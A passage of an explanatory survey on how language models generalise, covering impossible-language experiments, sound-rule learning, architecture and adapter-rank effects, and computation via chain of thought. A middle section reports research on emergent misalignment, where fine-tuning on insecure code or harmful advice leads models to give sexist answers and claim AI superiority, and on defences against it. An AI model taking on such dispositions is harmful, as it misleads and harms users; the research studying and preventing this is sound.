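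Part of this pattern fits information locality. Swapping neighbours disturbs the order of nearby words throughout a sentence. Full reversal preserves all distances, and swapping two tokens near the start leaves most of the sentence unchanged. The fixed shuffle is harder to explain, because both earlier studies found it clearly harder to learn than the real language and no such gap stands out here.

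Ziv and colleagues' set-up differed from that of Kallini and colleagues in several ways. They split text only at spaces, so each token was a whole word, and they did not increase the learning rate gradually at the start of training. They argue that such choices should not overturn the results of a method for telling possible from impossible languages. The complaint is reasonable, and it counts against drawing strong conclusions from small gaps in any of these studies.

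But the curves would also coincide if the models had not learned much about word order. A model that had learned only how common each word is would have the same perplexity on every reordering of the same words. The count of 28 out of 54 also ignores the size of each difference, and chance can determine which of two nearly identical curves is lower. The researchers report about 81 hours of computing at roughly an hour per experiment, which matches a single run for each of the 81 versions of the text. Repeated runs would show which small differences are real.

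### Negation by odd and even

Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, tested a rule based on parity, a function that is hard for transformers to learn. The rule puts "not" at the end of a sentence with an odd number of words and at the beginning of one with an even number. "The girl is given cats" has five words and becomes "The girl is given cats not", while the six-word "The horse has enjoyed the school" becomes "Not the horse has enjoyed the school". They compared ordinary English with this language and with a version of English in which whole sentences were reversed.

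They report the *loss*, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. These are the figures for GPT-2 small at the end of training:

| Training text | English | Parity negation | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 simple generated sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| The 100 million words that Kallini and colleagues used | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

The parity language looks much harder than English on the small dataset, but the gap disappears on the large one. Wang and Ma suggest that more data may help a model learn some kinds of unnatural rule.

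Neither figure shows whether the model learned the parity rule. Suppose a model knows everything about the language except the rule, and guesses with even odds whether "not" comes first or last. Guessing adds at most one bit per sentence to its loss, or 0.69 in the units of the table. In a sentence of seven words, including "not", that is about 0.1 per word. The gap on the small dataset was 0.8, so something other than parity must have caused most of it. In the large dataset, where sentences average about ten words, guessing would add even less per word, so a model could have a loss close to that of English without having learned the rule. A proper test would examine only where the model puts "not", much as Kallini and colleagues examined only the verb marker.

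The result for reversal is also puzzling. On the large dataset, the loss was 0.73 higher, which means perplexity roughly doubled, whereas Jia and colleagues found a gap of 1 per cent. Wang and Ma ran each condition once and caution against statistical conclusions, so we can't tell from these figures how hard reversal is.

They also trained LSTMs, which showed much smaller differences between the three languages. This agrees with Mitchell and Bowers's experiment and suggests that the early and later studies disagree partly because they used different kinds of network. Again, though, this result depends on single runs.

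### Larger models that already know English

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion weights, and most of the gaps shrank. For the fixed shuffle, the gap fell from 58 per cent in GPT-2 to 37 per cent in a Llama model with three billion weights and 17 per cent in the largest Qwen model. For word hop, it fell to 13 per cent in the Llama model and about 1 per cent in the Qwen model. The Llama models had a slightly lower perplexity on fully reversed English than on its control.

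The random shuffle was the exception, as its gap grew with model size within each family, from 34 to 39 per cent among the Qwen models. This makes sense because a better model gains more from English word order, which a random shuffle permanently destroys.

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models learn to rely on meaning more than on grammar, and can therefore learn any language from which the meaning is still recoverable. They take this as support for Chomsky's side. But the large models had already been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, so the experiment measured how well they adapted to an altered version of it. A model already trained on English may only have to learn how to undo the alteration, which is a different task from learning the altered language as a first language.

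Size also explains less than the title suggests. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, had a gap of only 2 per cent on word hop, far below that of a Llama model six times its size. Among the Qwen models, a 28-fold increase in size reduced the gap for the fixed shuffle only from 22 to 17 per cent. Another difference between the families, such as their earlier training or how they divide text into tokens, must account for much of the change.

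### Hard because unnatural, or hard because complicated?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, accept that some impossible languages are harder for models, but deny that this has anything to do with human language. A random shuffle has no order to learn. Nine tokens can come in 362,880 orders, and no learner could predict which one comes next. The fixed shuffle has a separate, unrelated rule for each sentence length, and the learner has to find each one. Specifying an arbitrary order takes about 18 bits for nine tokens and 61 bits for 20. A model that reads from left to right also cannot determine which order applies until it can infer the sentence's length.

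They add that the "no free lunch" theorems imply any learner must do badly on some kinds of data, so finding a few hard languages is no surprise. They give more weight to the finding that models learn other impossible languages, such as partially reversed English, almost as easily as real ones. They think this is enough to rule models out as an account of how humans learn.

The objection holds for the two whole-sentence shuffles. It holds less well for even–odd, which has one short rule for sentences of every length and still raised GPT-2's perplexity by 30 per cent. The same is true of the local shuffles. An arbitrary order for five tokens takes less than seven bits to specify and applies everywhere, but Kallini and colleagues found the resulting language clearly harder to learn than English. Complexity cannot be the whole explanation, and information locality accounts for these cases better.

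Futrell and Mahowald reply that Bowers and Mitchell misdescribe the results, since every altered language that Kallini and colleagues tested was harder than its control. Both sides are describing the same curves, in which English came out ahead each time, but only slightly for some languages. For GPT-2, the claim by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull that models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility" is wrong about most of the shuffles but close to right about reversal.

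The deeper disagreement is about what a model has to do to be informative. Bowers and Mitchell expect a model of human learning to fail where humans fail. Futrell and Mahowald think it is enough for the model to have some biases that match the structure of language, even if those biases are soft and also useful for other tasks. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, likewise see no need for a sharp line between learning a language and failing to learn it, and they think human learning is also a matter of degree. They argue that researchers should infer a model's biases from its pattern of successes and failures, state how these might correspond to human biases, and then change the model and test it again.

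Humans may not fail on these languages either. In an experiment by Musso and colleagues that Futrell and Mahowald cite, native German speakers studied versions of Italian and Japanese that mixed real and invented rules. One invented rule formed a question by reversing the whole sentence, and another put the negation after the third word. People learned both kinds of rule, but they responded faster to the real ones. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, rose as they learned the real rules but not the invented ones.

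People had less success with invented rules in an earlier experiment by Neil Smith and colleagues, who taught an artificial language called Epun to a group of ordinary adults and to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages but limited abilities elsewhere. The ordinary adults eventually learned to express negation by reversing the subject and the verb, but Christopher did not. Nobody mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of the sentence. The researchers concluded that Christopher had only his language faculty to rely on, while the others could treat some of the rules as puzzles.

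If that is right, "impossible" means impossible for the language faculty, and a person may still learn the rule by other means. A language model has no such division, or at least none that its designers built in, so its overall success on a rule is hard to compare with that of either part of a human mind. The decisive experiment can't be run on people because, as Kallini and Potts note, it would be deeply unethical to raise a child with only an impossible language.

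### Choosing between a counting rule and a phrase rule

In 2025 the linguist Tim Hunter raised a different objection, that Kallini and colleagues never compared their impossible languages with ones based on phrase structure. In the control for the hop languages, the marker comes directly after the verb. A learner can follow that rule without knowing anything about phrases, by counting zero words past the verb. The marker is also closer to the verb than in the hop languages, so GPT-2 may have learned the control faster only because the distance was shorter. The experiment would then show a preference for short distances and nothing about counting.

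A fairer comparison would use a natural rule that also puts the marker some way from the verb. For example, the marker could follow the verb's object, however long that is:

| Rule | Object of four words | Object of two words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S | He clean his bookshelf every single S morning |
| After the object | He clean his very messy bookshelf S | He clean his bookshelf S every single morning |

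If GPT-2 learned the second rule faster than the first when their average distances were similar, locality alone would not explain the difference. Hunter proposed new pairs of languages to test for this kind of difference, and Kallini and Potts accept that it is a good question which models, if any, would show it.

Researchers could also use the same pair of rules to test which one a model learns when its training data fit both. They could train it only on sentences whose object has exactly four words, then test it on sentences with shorter objects. None of the experiments on altered languages did this. Each model was trained on plenty of text that followed its own rule and contradicted the natural one. Those experiments measure how well or how fast a model learns a rule that the data require, so they provide little evidence about which rule it would learn if the data allowed either.

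The zebra questions come closest to such a test. "Move the first auxiliary" depends on linear order, so it is an impossible rule by Moro's definition, yet it fitted the training data as well as the natural rule did. Futrell and Mahowald stress that transformers trained to predict every word learned the natural rule. This is some evidence that flexible learners will learn natural rules, but it covers only one pair of rules in a small fragment of English, and other networks and training objectives gave different results.

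Kallini and Potts would also like to change the networks themselves. Many current models in effect have perfect memory for long sequences of words. A model with a weaker memory might have to depend more on nearby words, which could bring its preferences closer to those of human learners.

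## Whether a narrower learner generalises more plausibly

Kallini and Potts suggest weakening a learner's memory, which is one of several ways to narrow a learner and test whether it then generalises more as people do. Researchers have also given networks new preferences before teaching them a task, changed what a network's design can compute, and limited how many weights later training can adjust. A narrower learner may favour rules that people find natural, but it may also simply learn less.

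### Preferences for certain sound rules

Elsner and Black wanted a transformer that learns sound patterns roughly as people do. They started with ByT5, a transformer trained on text in many languages that reads one byte, usually one letter, at a time. They compared it with three versions given extra training on artificial rules.

Matthias Lindemann and colleagues designed this extra training. The model receives a table describing a small random finite-state machine, followed by a string, and must produce that machine's output for the string. One version trained on general finite-state machines, another only on strictly 2-local ones, and the third on machines that apply a local rule to a tier. To teach a model a new rule, the researchers replace the table with adjustable numbers and train them together with the network on examples. The numbers need not describe a machine of the familiar type,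 so the extra training creates a preference for such machines but does not rule out other rules.

The main test used four invented rules that change "a" to "A" after an "e". Applied to Spanish words, they work like this:

| "a" changes | fea | mesa | letra | hebilla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| directly after "e" | feA | mesa | letra | hebilla |
| one letter further on | fea | mesA | letra | hebilla |
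| exactly two letters further on | fea | mesa | letrA | hebilla |
| anywhere after "e" | feA | mesA | letrA | hebillA |

The last rule resembles vowel harmony. The third rule requires counting and is implausible for a human language.

The score for each rule is the share of words that a model correctly changes, plus the share it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. A model that copies every word scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. These are the median scores after training on ten examples of each of six kinds of word:

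| Model | Directly after | One letter on | Two letters on | Anywhere after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByT5 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Trained on general machines | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Trained on local rules | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Trained on tiers | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

In every model, including ByT5, the score fell from the first rule to the third as the distance grew. The models therefore had a preference for local rules before any training on artificial rules.

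Elsner and Black conclude that only the model trained on tiers was biased towards the harmony-like rule over the counting rule, because only that model learned the harmony-like rule faster. Their scores only partly support this. With ten examples of each kind, all four models did better on the harmony-like rule. With 30, only the model trained on local rules did worse on it (0.74 against 0.83). The comparison also favours the harmony-like rule, because it applies to four of the six kinds of word, while the counting rule is certain to apply to only one.

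The benefit of training on tiers is clearer when we compare models on the same rule. With 20 examples of each kind, the tier model had a perfect median score on the harmony-like rule, while ByT5 scored 0.85. The tier model therefore needed fewer examples to learn a plausible rule. But each model learned from data that followed a single rule, so the experiment does not show which rule a model would choose if the data fitted both a plausible rule and an implausible one.

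The narrower preference for local rules mostly lowered scores. With ten examples, the model trained on local rules scored below the one trained on general machines for all four invented rules. With 100 words of Turkish, which has vowel harmony, it scored 0.49 against the other model's 0.74, although the two were almost level after 1,000 words. It scored lower even on a local rule of German, which makes a final "d" sound like "t", with 0.78 against 0.95 after 400 words.

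All the models also needed fewer examples to learn to change "d" after an "a" than before one, a preference that people do not seem to have. With ten examples, ByT5 scored 1.00 on the first rule and 0.42 on the second. In the P-base collection of sound patterns, sounds adapt to a following sound about twice as often as to a preceding one. Elsner and Black attribute the models' preference to left-to-right processing, whereas speakers plan the next sound before they finish the current one.

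Caleb Belth's learner, which tries strictly local rules first, did better on real languages with little data. It could learn two Polish sound rules from a dataset so small that no transformer reached a clearly positive score with 40 words. This is some evidence for a strict order of search. However, Belth's learner also receives each sound's features, so it can treat similar sounds alike, whereas the transformers had to work from letters. We cannot tell how much of its success comes from preferring local rules.

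### A designer's prior inside a network

Elsner and Black's method is part of a wider effort to give networks the preferences of a Bayesian learner. Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths described one version in 2025, in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. The designer chooses a prior over artificial languages and draws many languages from it. For each language, the method trains a copy of the network, then adjusts the original network's starting weights so that a copy would have learned that language faster. The network's design stays the same, but its new starting weights bias it towards languages that are likely under the prior.

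Elsner and Black report that networks that start from structured artificial languages, including McCoy and Griffiths's network, learn the syntax of human languages faster from small datasets. In an earlier study, McCoy and colleagues generated rules for dividing words into syllables by ranking four constraints in random orders. A network prepared on these rules learned languages with a consistent ranking faster than an unprepared one. The method therefore transfers a preference to the network, but the designer still has to choose a sensible prior, since one that favoured reversed words would presumably produce a network that learned to reverse words quickly.

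Nur Lan, Roni Katzir and colleagues instead applied minimum description length to the network itself. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), they scored each network by the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to describe the training data using the network. Ordinary training reduces only the second number. The combined score does not change smoothly with the weights, so they used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the best ones.

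The search produced small networks for languages such as the one whose strings are some a's followed by the same number of b's. The networks were simple enough for the researchers to prove that some of them were correct for strings of any length. In 2024 they showed that, for this language, an exactly correct LSTM is not an optimum of the usual training objective, even with common penalties on large weights, but is an optimum of the description-length score. The usual objective can favour a wrong network partly because fitting accidents of the sample, such as the length of its longest string, slightly lowers the training error.

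Here a stronger preference for simplicity clearly led to a more plausible rule, since the networks learned to count rather than just approximating the lengths they had seen. But the languages were tiny, and an evolutionary search over whole networks would be very hard to apply to a large language model.

### A design that can compute more

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for widening the hypothesis space. They think a network should be able to represent as many natural problems as possible, as long as it remains practical to train on large amounts of data. Like Wilson, they expect a built-in preference for simple functions to keep such a network from overfitting.

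Suppose a program gives five variables different values, then swaps two of them on each later line. To find the final value of one variable, a reader has to follow the swaps in order. If a standard conjecture about circuits is correct, no transformer can find that value for programs of every length.

A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each symbol, can follow the swaps. But its state has a fixed size, so it cannot look up any chosen item in a list that keeps growing. Attention is good at such lookups, so Merrill and colleagues combined the two kinds of layer. They proved that the hybrid can follow swaps and then use the result to look up an item. They also proved that neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can do both for inputs of every length, though for transformers this again depends on the conjecture.

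Small trained networks behaved as the proofs predicted. The hybrid remained essentially perfect as the combined task became longer, while the other two got worse. The hybrid's accuracy on the longest version fell to 57 per cent without the feature that lets its recurrent layers represent a swap.

They then trained a hybrid language model with seven billion weights and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size with nearly the same training. The hybrid replaced three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones. It matched Olmo 3's error in predicting web text after training on 35 per cent fewer tokens, and its score on a broad set of exam questions after training on 49 per cent fewer.

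The hybrid's advantage was less uniform on other tests. After the first stage of training, it was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but slightly worse at code and general question answering. After a second stage, it led in all five areas. It was ahead on two of four benchmarks that Olmo 3's developers had not used during development, and slightly behind on the other two.

Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models at many sizes and fitted a standard formula to their errors:

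loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, *B* was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and this was the only statistically clear difference. If everything else were equal, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as much data as the hybrid to make the last term equally small, since (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8. In the full projections, this factor ranges from 1.3 for models with one billion weights to 1.9 for models with 70 billion.

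Merrill and colleagues explain the saving by treating language modelling as many small tasks. A network that can represent more of these tasks can learn more from the same text. This explanation is plausible, but replacing layers changes more than expressive power. An architecture can also be able to represent a solution in theory but tend to learn a different one in practice, as the transformer's failures on parity showed.

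These results count against the idea that a wider hypothesis space must make learning slower, since the transformer could compute less but needed more data. Ordinary benchmarks cannot show whether the transformer's generalisations were more natural, because they do not test which rule a model learns when several fit its training data.

### When a preference for simplicity hurts

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed a smaller part of the design, the function that each unit in a network applies to its total input. This function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of a ReLU network tends to change gradually as its input changes.

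The researchers searched for better functions by representing each one as a line through about 50 adjustable points. They trained a network with one version of the function, measured its error on separate examples, and adjusted the points to reduce that error. They then repeated this with new random weights so that the function would be useful for later networks too.

The new functions barely improved on ReLU for recognising handwritten digits and small photographs. When the network had to give its answer as a number instead of choosing a category, with the same pictures and correct answers, ReLU networks were much less accurate and the new functions clearly helped. On 16 tabular datasets, the learned functions closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees, which can represent sudden changes more easily.

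The largest gain was on 22 tasks with abstract operations, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 27. A single function learned from all the tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9 to 61.5 per cent. For addition with remainders, the best function looked like a wave, which suits answers that repeat.

Teney and colleagues describe these solutions as more complex because their output rises and falls more between inputs. But "add and take the remainder" is very simple when measured by description length. ReLU networks have the wrong simplicity bias for this task, and a stronger preference for smooth functions would presumably make them worse at it.

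One experiment tested which of two rules a network would learn. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either part was enough to give the right answer. ReLU networks relied on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, they did no better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. A different activation function made the network rely more on the photograph, though with enough training it again relied mainly on simpler features.

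To find that function, the researchers used validation images in which only the photograph gave the answer. The information that separated the two rules therefore entered through the choice of design, much as moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels added it to the training data. The method can make a network favour an intended rule only if someone already has examples that show which rule they intend.

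### The rank of an adapter

Fine-tuning allows a more literal kind of narrowing. A developer can fine-tune a language model by adjusting all its weights, or by keeping them fixed and training a small adapter. In the most common kind of adapter, called LoRA, a large table of weights *W* becomes *W* + *BA*. If the table is 5,120 by 5,120, *A* has *r* rows and 5,120 columns, and *B* has 5,120 rows and *r* columns, where *r* is the adapter's rank.

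| What training can adjust | Adjustable numbers in one table |
| --- | --- |
| All weights | 26,214,400 |
| Rank-32 adapter | 327,680 |
| Rank-1 adapter | 10,240 |

A rank-1 adapter measures how strongly the input points in one direction, then adds a proportional amount of one fixed direction to the output. Training sets both directions.

Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, proved a limit on how differently an adapted network can perform on training data and new data. Apart from logarithmic terms and constants, this generalisation gap is at most

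√r / √N

where *N* is the number of training examples. Reducing the rank from 32 to 1 makes the bound about 5.7 times smaller. Keeping the rank at 32 would require 32 times as many examples for the same improvement.

The proof resembles the one for a finite set of rules. An adapter can represent infinitely many functions, but a finite collection can approximate them all. The logarithm of that collection's size grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable weights, and so to *r*. This logarithm replaces ln|H| in the earlier bounds. The bound contains a square root because it allows for training errors.

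The theorem assumes that one of the two tables, *A* or *B*, keeps its random values during training, and that the adjustable weights stay within a fixed range. Like the earlier bounds, it assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. In experiments with image classification, the gap generally increased with rank, though more slowly than √r. Higher ranks also fitted the training data better. A small gap can occur with a large error, since a very limited adapter can do equally badly on training examples and new ones.

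### Narrow advice and broad misbehaviour

A rank-1 adapter can change a model's character, even though the bound alone might suggest it is too small. In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that one was enough to cause *emergent misalignment*, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrowly harmful data. They trained models on harmful advice about a single subject, such as medicine, finance or extreme sports. The models' answers to unrelated questions then included sexist claims and arguments that AI is superior to people.

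This does not contradict the theorem. Suppose an adapted model gives bad advice on nearly all its medical training questions and nearly all new questions from the same collection. Its generalisation gap is close to zero, as we would expect from the bound. The bound does not cover a question such as "Which historical figures do you admire?", because it comes from a different source.

The rank also limits the change to the weights, but a small change may have a large effect on behaviour. A pretrained model has learned to continue text by many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. If it had 1,024 general ways of answering, ten bits would be enough to pick one. A rule such as "be malicious, but only about medicine" would need those ten bits plus a way to recognise medical questions. The broad rule can therefore be shorter than the narrow one, as Betley and colleagues suggested for the 19th-century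 bird names.

The adapter has enough room to learn the narrow behaviour, so a lack of capacity does not force this result. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a single direction inside the model can also represent the narrow behaviour, and that models learned it when the researchers penalised changes to their answers on other subjects. The broad solution was more efficient, because it reduced the training error more for a given size of weight change, and more stable, because small random disturbances to the adapter harmed it less.

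In the slides for a talk on *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo acknowledged that these measures have no strong theoretical basis and that the researchers had not tested whether they predict how other models generalise. The measures describe why training may have led to one solution rather than another in a known case.

### When less capacity means a broader effect

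An adapter's limits may sometimes make the broad solution more likely. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the 32-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers that did not mention their security flaws. After training with a rank-32 adapter, 3.4 per cent of the model's replies to eight unrelated questions were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after training all the weights.

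Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the general disposition acts as a shortcut. A small adapter can reduce its error on insecure code by making the model more malicious overall. When all the weights can be trained, the model can learn the unusual code itself without the shortcut. Among adapters, the strength of the effect depended on both rank and learning rate.

With harmful medical advice, by contrast, adjusting all the weights still made about a fifth of the model's replies misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt think this is because medical advice is closer to the test questions in the model's internal representations, so the behaviour spreads even without a limit on capacity.

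The striking contrast on insecure code comes from one family of models and rests on low rates of misbehaviour, and the two methods used different learning rates. Other evidence points the opposite way. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examined a bias towards harmless tasks that appears when a model predicts the user's side of a conversation. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, rank-1 adapters trained on bad financial or sports advice left about half of this bias, while rank-32 adapters removed far more. Less capacity can therefore be associated with a broader or a narrower effect, depending on the data and on what researchers measure.

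### A disposition the model already has

The explanation based on existing dispositions predicts that earlier training matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in an artificial world where each task had an aligned and a misaligned version. The researchers varied how much misaligned data the first training included. They then trained every model on the aligned versions, and finally fine-tuned it on the misaligned version of a single task.

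For a hard task, more early exposure made the misaligned behaviour spread further. The ratio of its effect on other areas to its effect on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The experiment changes the suspected cause directly, which is hard to do with a full-sized language model, but its tasks are much simpler than anything resembling character.

Drake and Eberstadt found more direct signs of a shared disposition in real models. They identified a direction inside one misaligned model and added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.83 per cent of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent when random directions were added. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain if each adapter creates its misbehaviour from nothing.

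In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object to the idea that fine-tuning switches on a single evil persona. They measured how close 822 test questions were to the fine-tuning data inside each model before the harmful training. After that training, the models gave more malicious answers to the closer questions, and the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data.

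That correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of similar questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer that gave the best result, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For datasets of harmful advice, the closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which may give a model more opportunity to answer maliciously. The insecure code dataset did not clearly have this problem.

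Their other tests are also evidence against a single switch for misalignment. Presenting the same harmful content in a different format, such as rewriting advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. Directions from models trained on different kinds of advice were similar, but in one model the direction from insecure code had almost no similarity to the one from medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

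Earlier training still matters, since Li and colleagues predict the spread from what the original model already represents. The findings suggest that the model has several related dispositions, and that the data determine which one fine-tuning strengthens and on which questions it appears. This seems a better description than a complete second personality.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that the original model and the fine-tuning data both influenced how harmless a model's answers were after fine-tuning. The model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in harmlessness, but which questions were affected also depended on the fine-tuning data.

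Models trained on the human answers to chemistry questions that had the most negative votes also became broadly misaligned. Models trained on the most popular answers did too, to a lesser degree. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken a model's earlier safety training even when the new data contain nothing malicious, and some apparent changes of character may be partly due to this loss of safety training.

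### Narrowing through the data

How much a model learns also seems to matter. In most of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, a lower error on the harmful training data went with broader misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports results for 29 learning-rate schedules, all using the same model and financial advice data. None gave clearly better behaviour outside financial advice at a similar or lower training error. Stopping training early would presumably reduce the broader misalignment, but the model would also learn less of the narrow task.

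More specific interventions can separate the two. Drake and Eberstadt used inoculation, in which the training prompts tell the model to produce the bad behaviour, so that training changes its general behaviour less. This reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code from 4.75 per cent to none. By contrast, pushing a model away from the malicious direction while it learned bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 19 to 28 per cent. Blocking one internal route to a behaviour therefore does not guarantee that the model will learn a harmless alternative.

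Extra data can also help, but it matters which examples are chosen. Soligo and colleagues found that mixing harmful medical advice with good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that was harmful only about medicine. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compared four ways to prevent broad misalignment while still letting a model learn the narrow task, including steering with a malicious direction during training and penalising the model for moving too far from a safe one. The best method overall was to add ordinary instruction data, choosing the examples whose predictability differed most between an aligned model and a misaligned one.

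## Whether limits on a model survive in the system built around it

A limit on a model's weights, design or training applies only to the model. Most AI products are larger systems in which an ordinary program (the scaffold) calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory and tools, which can remove a limit that seemed firm.

Parity is an example. Transformers that answer in a single pass rarely learn to tell whether a long string has an odd number of ones. Suppose a scaffold instead shows the model one bit at a time, along with its previous answer. The model then has only four cases to learn. A 0 keeps the previous answer, whether "odd" or "even", and a 1 reverses it. A model that has memorised these cases can find the parity of a string of any length, because the scaffold stores the running answer and moves on to the next bit.

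A model can also create this memory itself by writing a chain of thought, intermediate text that it rereads before it answers. In principle, a transformer that does this can carry out any computation that a computer can.

### One step of a Turing machine at a time

The Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine's state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Despite this simple design, Turing machines can carry out any computation that a computer program can.

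The machine below adds one to a binary number. In the state "carry", it turns a 1 into a 0 and moves left. When it finds a 0, it turns it into a 1, moves right and switches to the state "return". It then moves right past the 0s until it reaches an empty cell, where it stops. It starts at the right-hand end of 011, which is 3 in binary:

| Step | Cell | State | Reads | Writes | Moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
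| 1 | 3 | carry | 1 | 0 | left |
| 2 | 2 | carry | 1 | 0 | left |
| 3 | 1 | carry | 0 | 1 | right |
| 4 | 2 | return | 0 | 0 | right |
| 5 | 3 | return | 0 | 0 | right |
| 6 | 4 | return | empty | nothing | stops |

The tape now contains 100, which is 4.

A transformer has no tape, but it can write a line of text for each step with the state, the symbol written and the move. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it can reconstruct the tape from these lines. To write the fifth line, for example, the transformer has to:

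1. Add up the moves so far. Left, left, right, right brings the head back to cell 3, where it started.
2. Find the most recent line in which the head was at cell 3, which is the first line.
3. Read off the symbol that the machine wrote then, a 0. (The original input still shows a 1 there.)
4. Apply the rule for a 0 in the state "return", which is to leave the 0 and move right.

Each line takes the same number of sequential operations, which suits a network with a fixed number of layers, and the text can grow for as long as the computation lasts. The weights need to contain only the machine's rules and a way to look things up.

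How much a transformer can compute in this way depends on how much it writes:

| Length of the text, for an input of length *n* | Yes/no problems that the transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| Proportional to log *n* | Only problems in TC⁰, the same limit as without any text |
| Proportional to *n* | All that need time proportional to *n*, and none that need more than about *n*² |
| Up to some power of *n* | Exactly those that need time up to some power of *n* |
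| Unlimited | All that a Turing machine can solve |

The two middle rows assume an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the best-matching positions.

### What a model can learn to compute this way

These results allow someone to set the weights by hand. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked what such a model could learn if it also had to handle chains of thought longer than any in its training, a form of length generalisation.

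In the set-up used by Kraus and colleagues, the learner sees every correct chain of thought up to some length. It chooses a simple transformer that predicts each next symbol correctly, and it succeeds if that transformer also gets longer chains right. Earlier work had proved that this idealised learner succeeds on any task with a program in C-RASP, the small counting language. Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can write the chain of thought for a yes/no problem, that problem must be in TC⁰, the class of constant-depth circuits with counting gates. A transformer that writes intermediate text can represent any computation, but under these assumptions the problems it can learn to solve at longer lengths are still within TC⁰, which also limits transformers that write no intermediate text.

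The proof assumes a fixed set of symbols and standard positional encodings, as well as the idealised learner. It does not establish how much longer than the training examples the test inputs must be before the learner fails, so a model might still handle problems outside TC⁰ that are twice as long as those examples.

C-RASP may also understate what real networks can do. It has no general way to find the most recent line about a given cell, but some of Altabaa and colleagues' networks learned one-hop induction, which closely resembles this step, and extended it to longer inputs. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the idealised learner than about trained transformers.

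The limit disappears if the set of symbols can grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues give each tape cell its own symbol, called a signpost, so the model can refer to it directly. Each line also records how the cell changed, for example from 1 to 0. The model can then work out what a cell contains by counting the changes of each kind, without finding the latest line about it. A cell that started as 1, changed to 0 five times and changed back four times must contain 0. With this format, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and the text grows only in proportion to the length of the input plus the machine's running time.

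Trained networks also benefited. Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. For parity, an ordinary chain of thought failed on longer inputs, but one that recorded changes worked up to twice the training length. For the string 1101, which has three ones, this chain is "even, odd, even, odd". The model alternates the two labels until it has written one more label than there are ones, so it only has to compare two counts. When the task was to track objects through a series of rearrangements, models with signposts succeeded up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved the results further. These figures come from the three best runs with each format, so typical runs may do worse.

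*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) applies the ceiling to sentences such as "either both true and it is not the case that false or false". If a standard conjecture holds, no TC⁰ circuits can evaluate these sentences at every depth of nesting, and Wei concludes that transformers cannot learn to do so. This conclusion depends on all of Kraus and colleagues' assumptions. Wei also notes that a compiler can evaluate such formulas at any depth without learning anything, because a programmer wrote the rules into it. A test score alone does not show whether a system learned its rules or had them built in.

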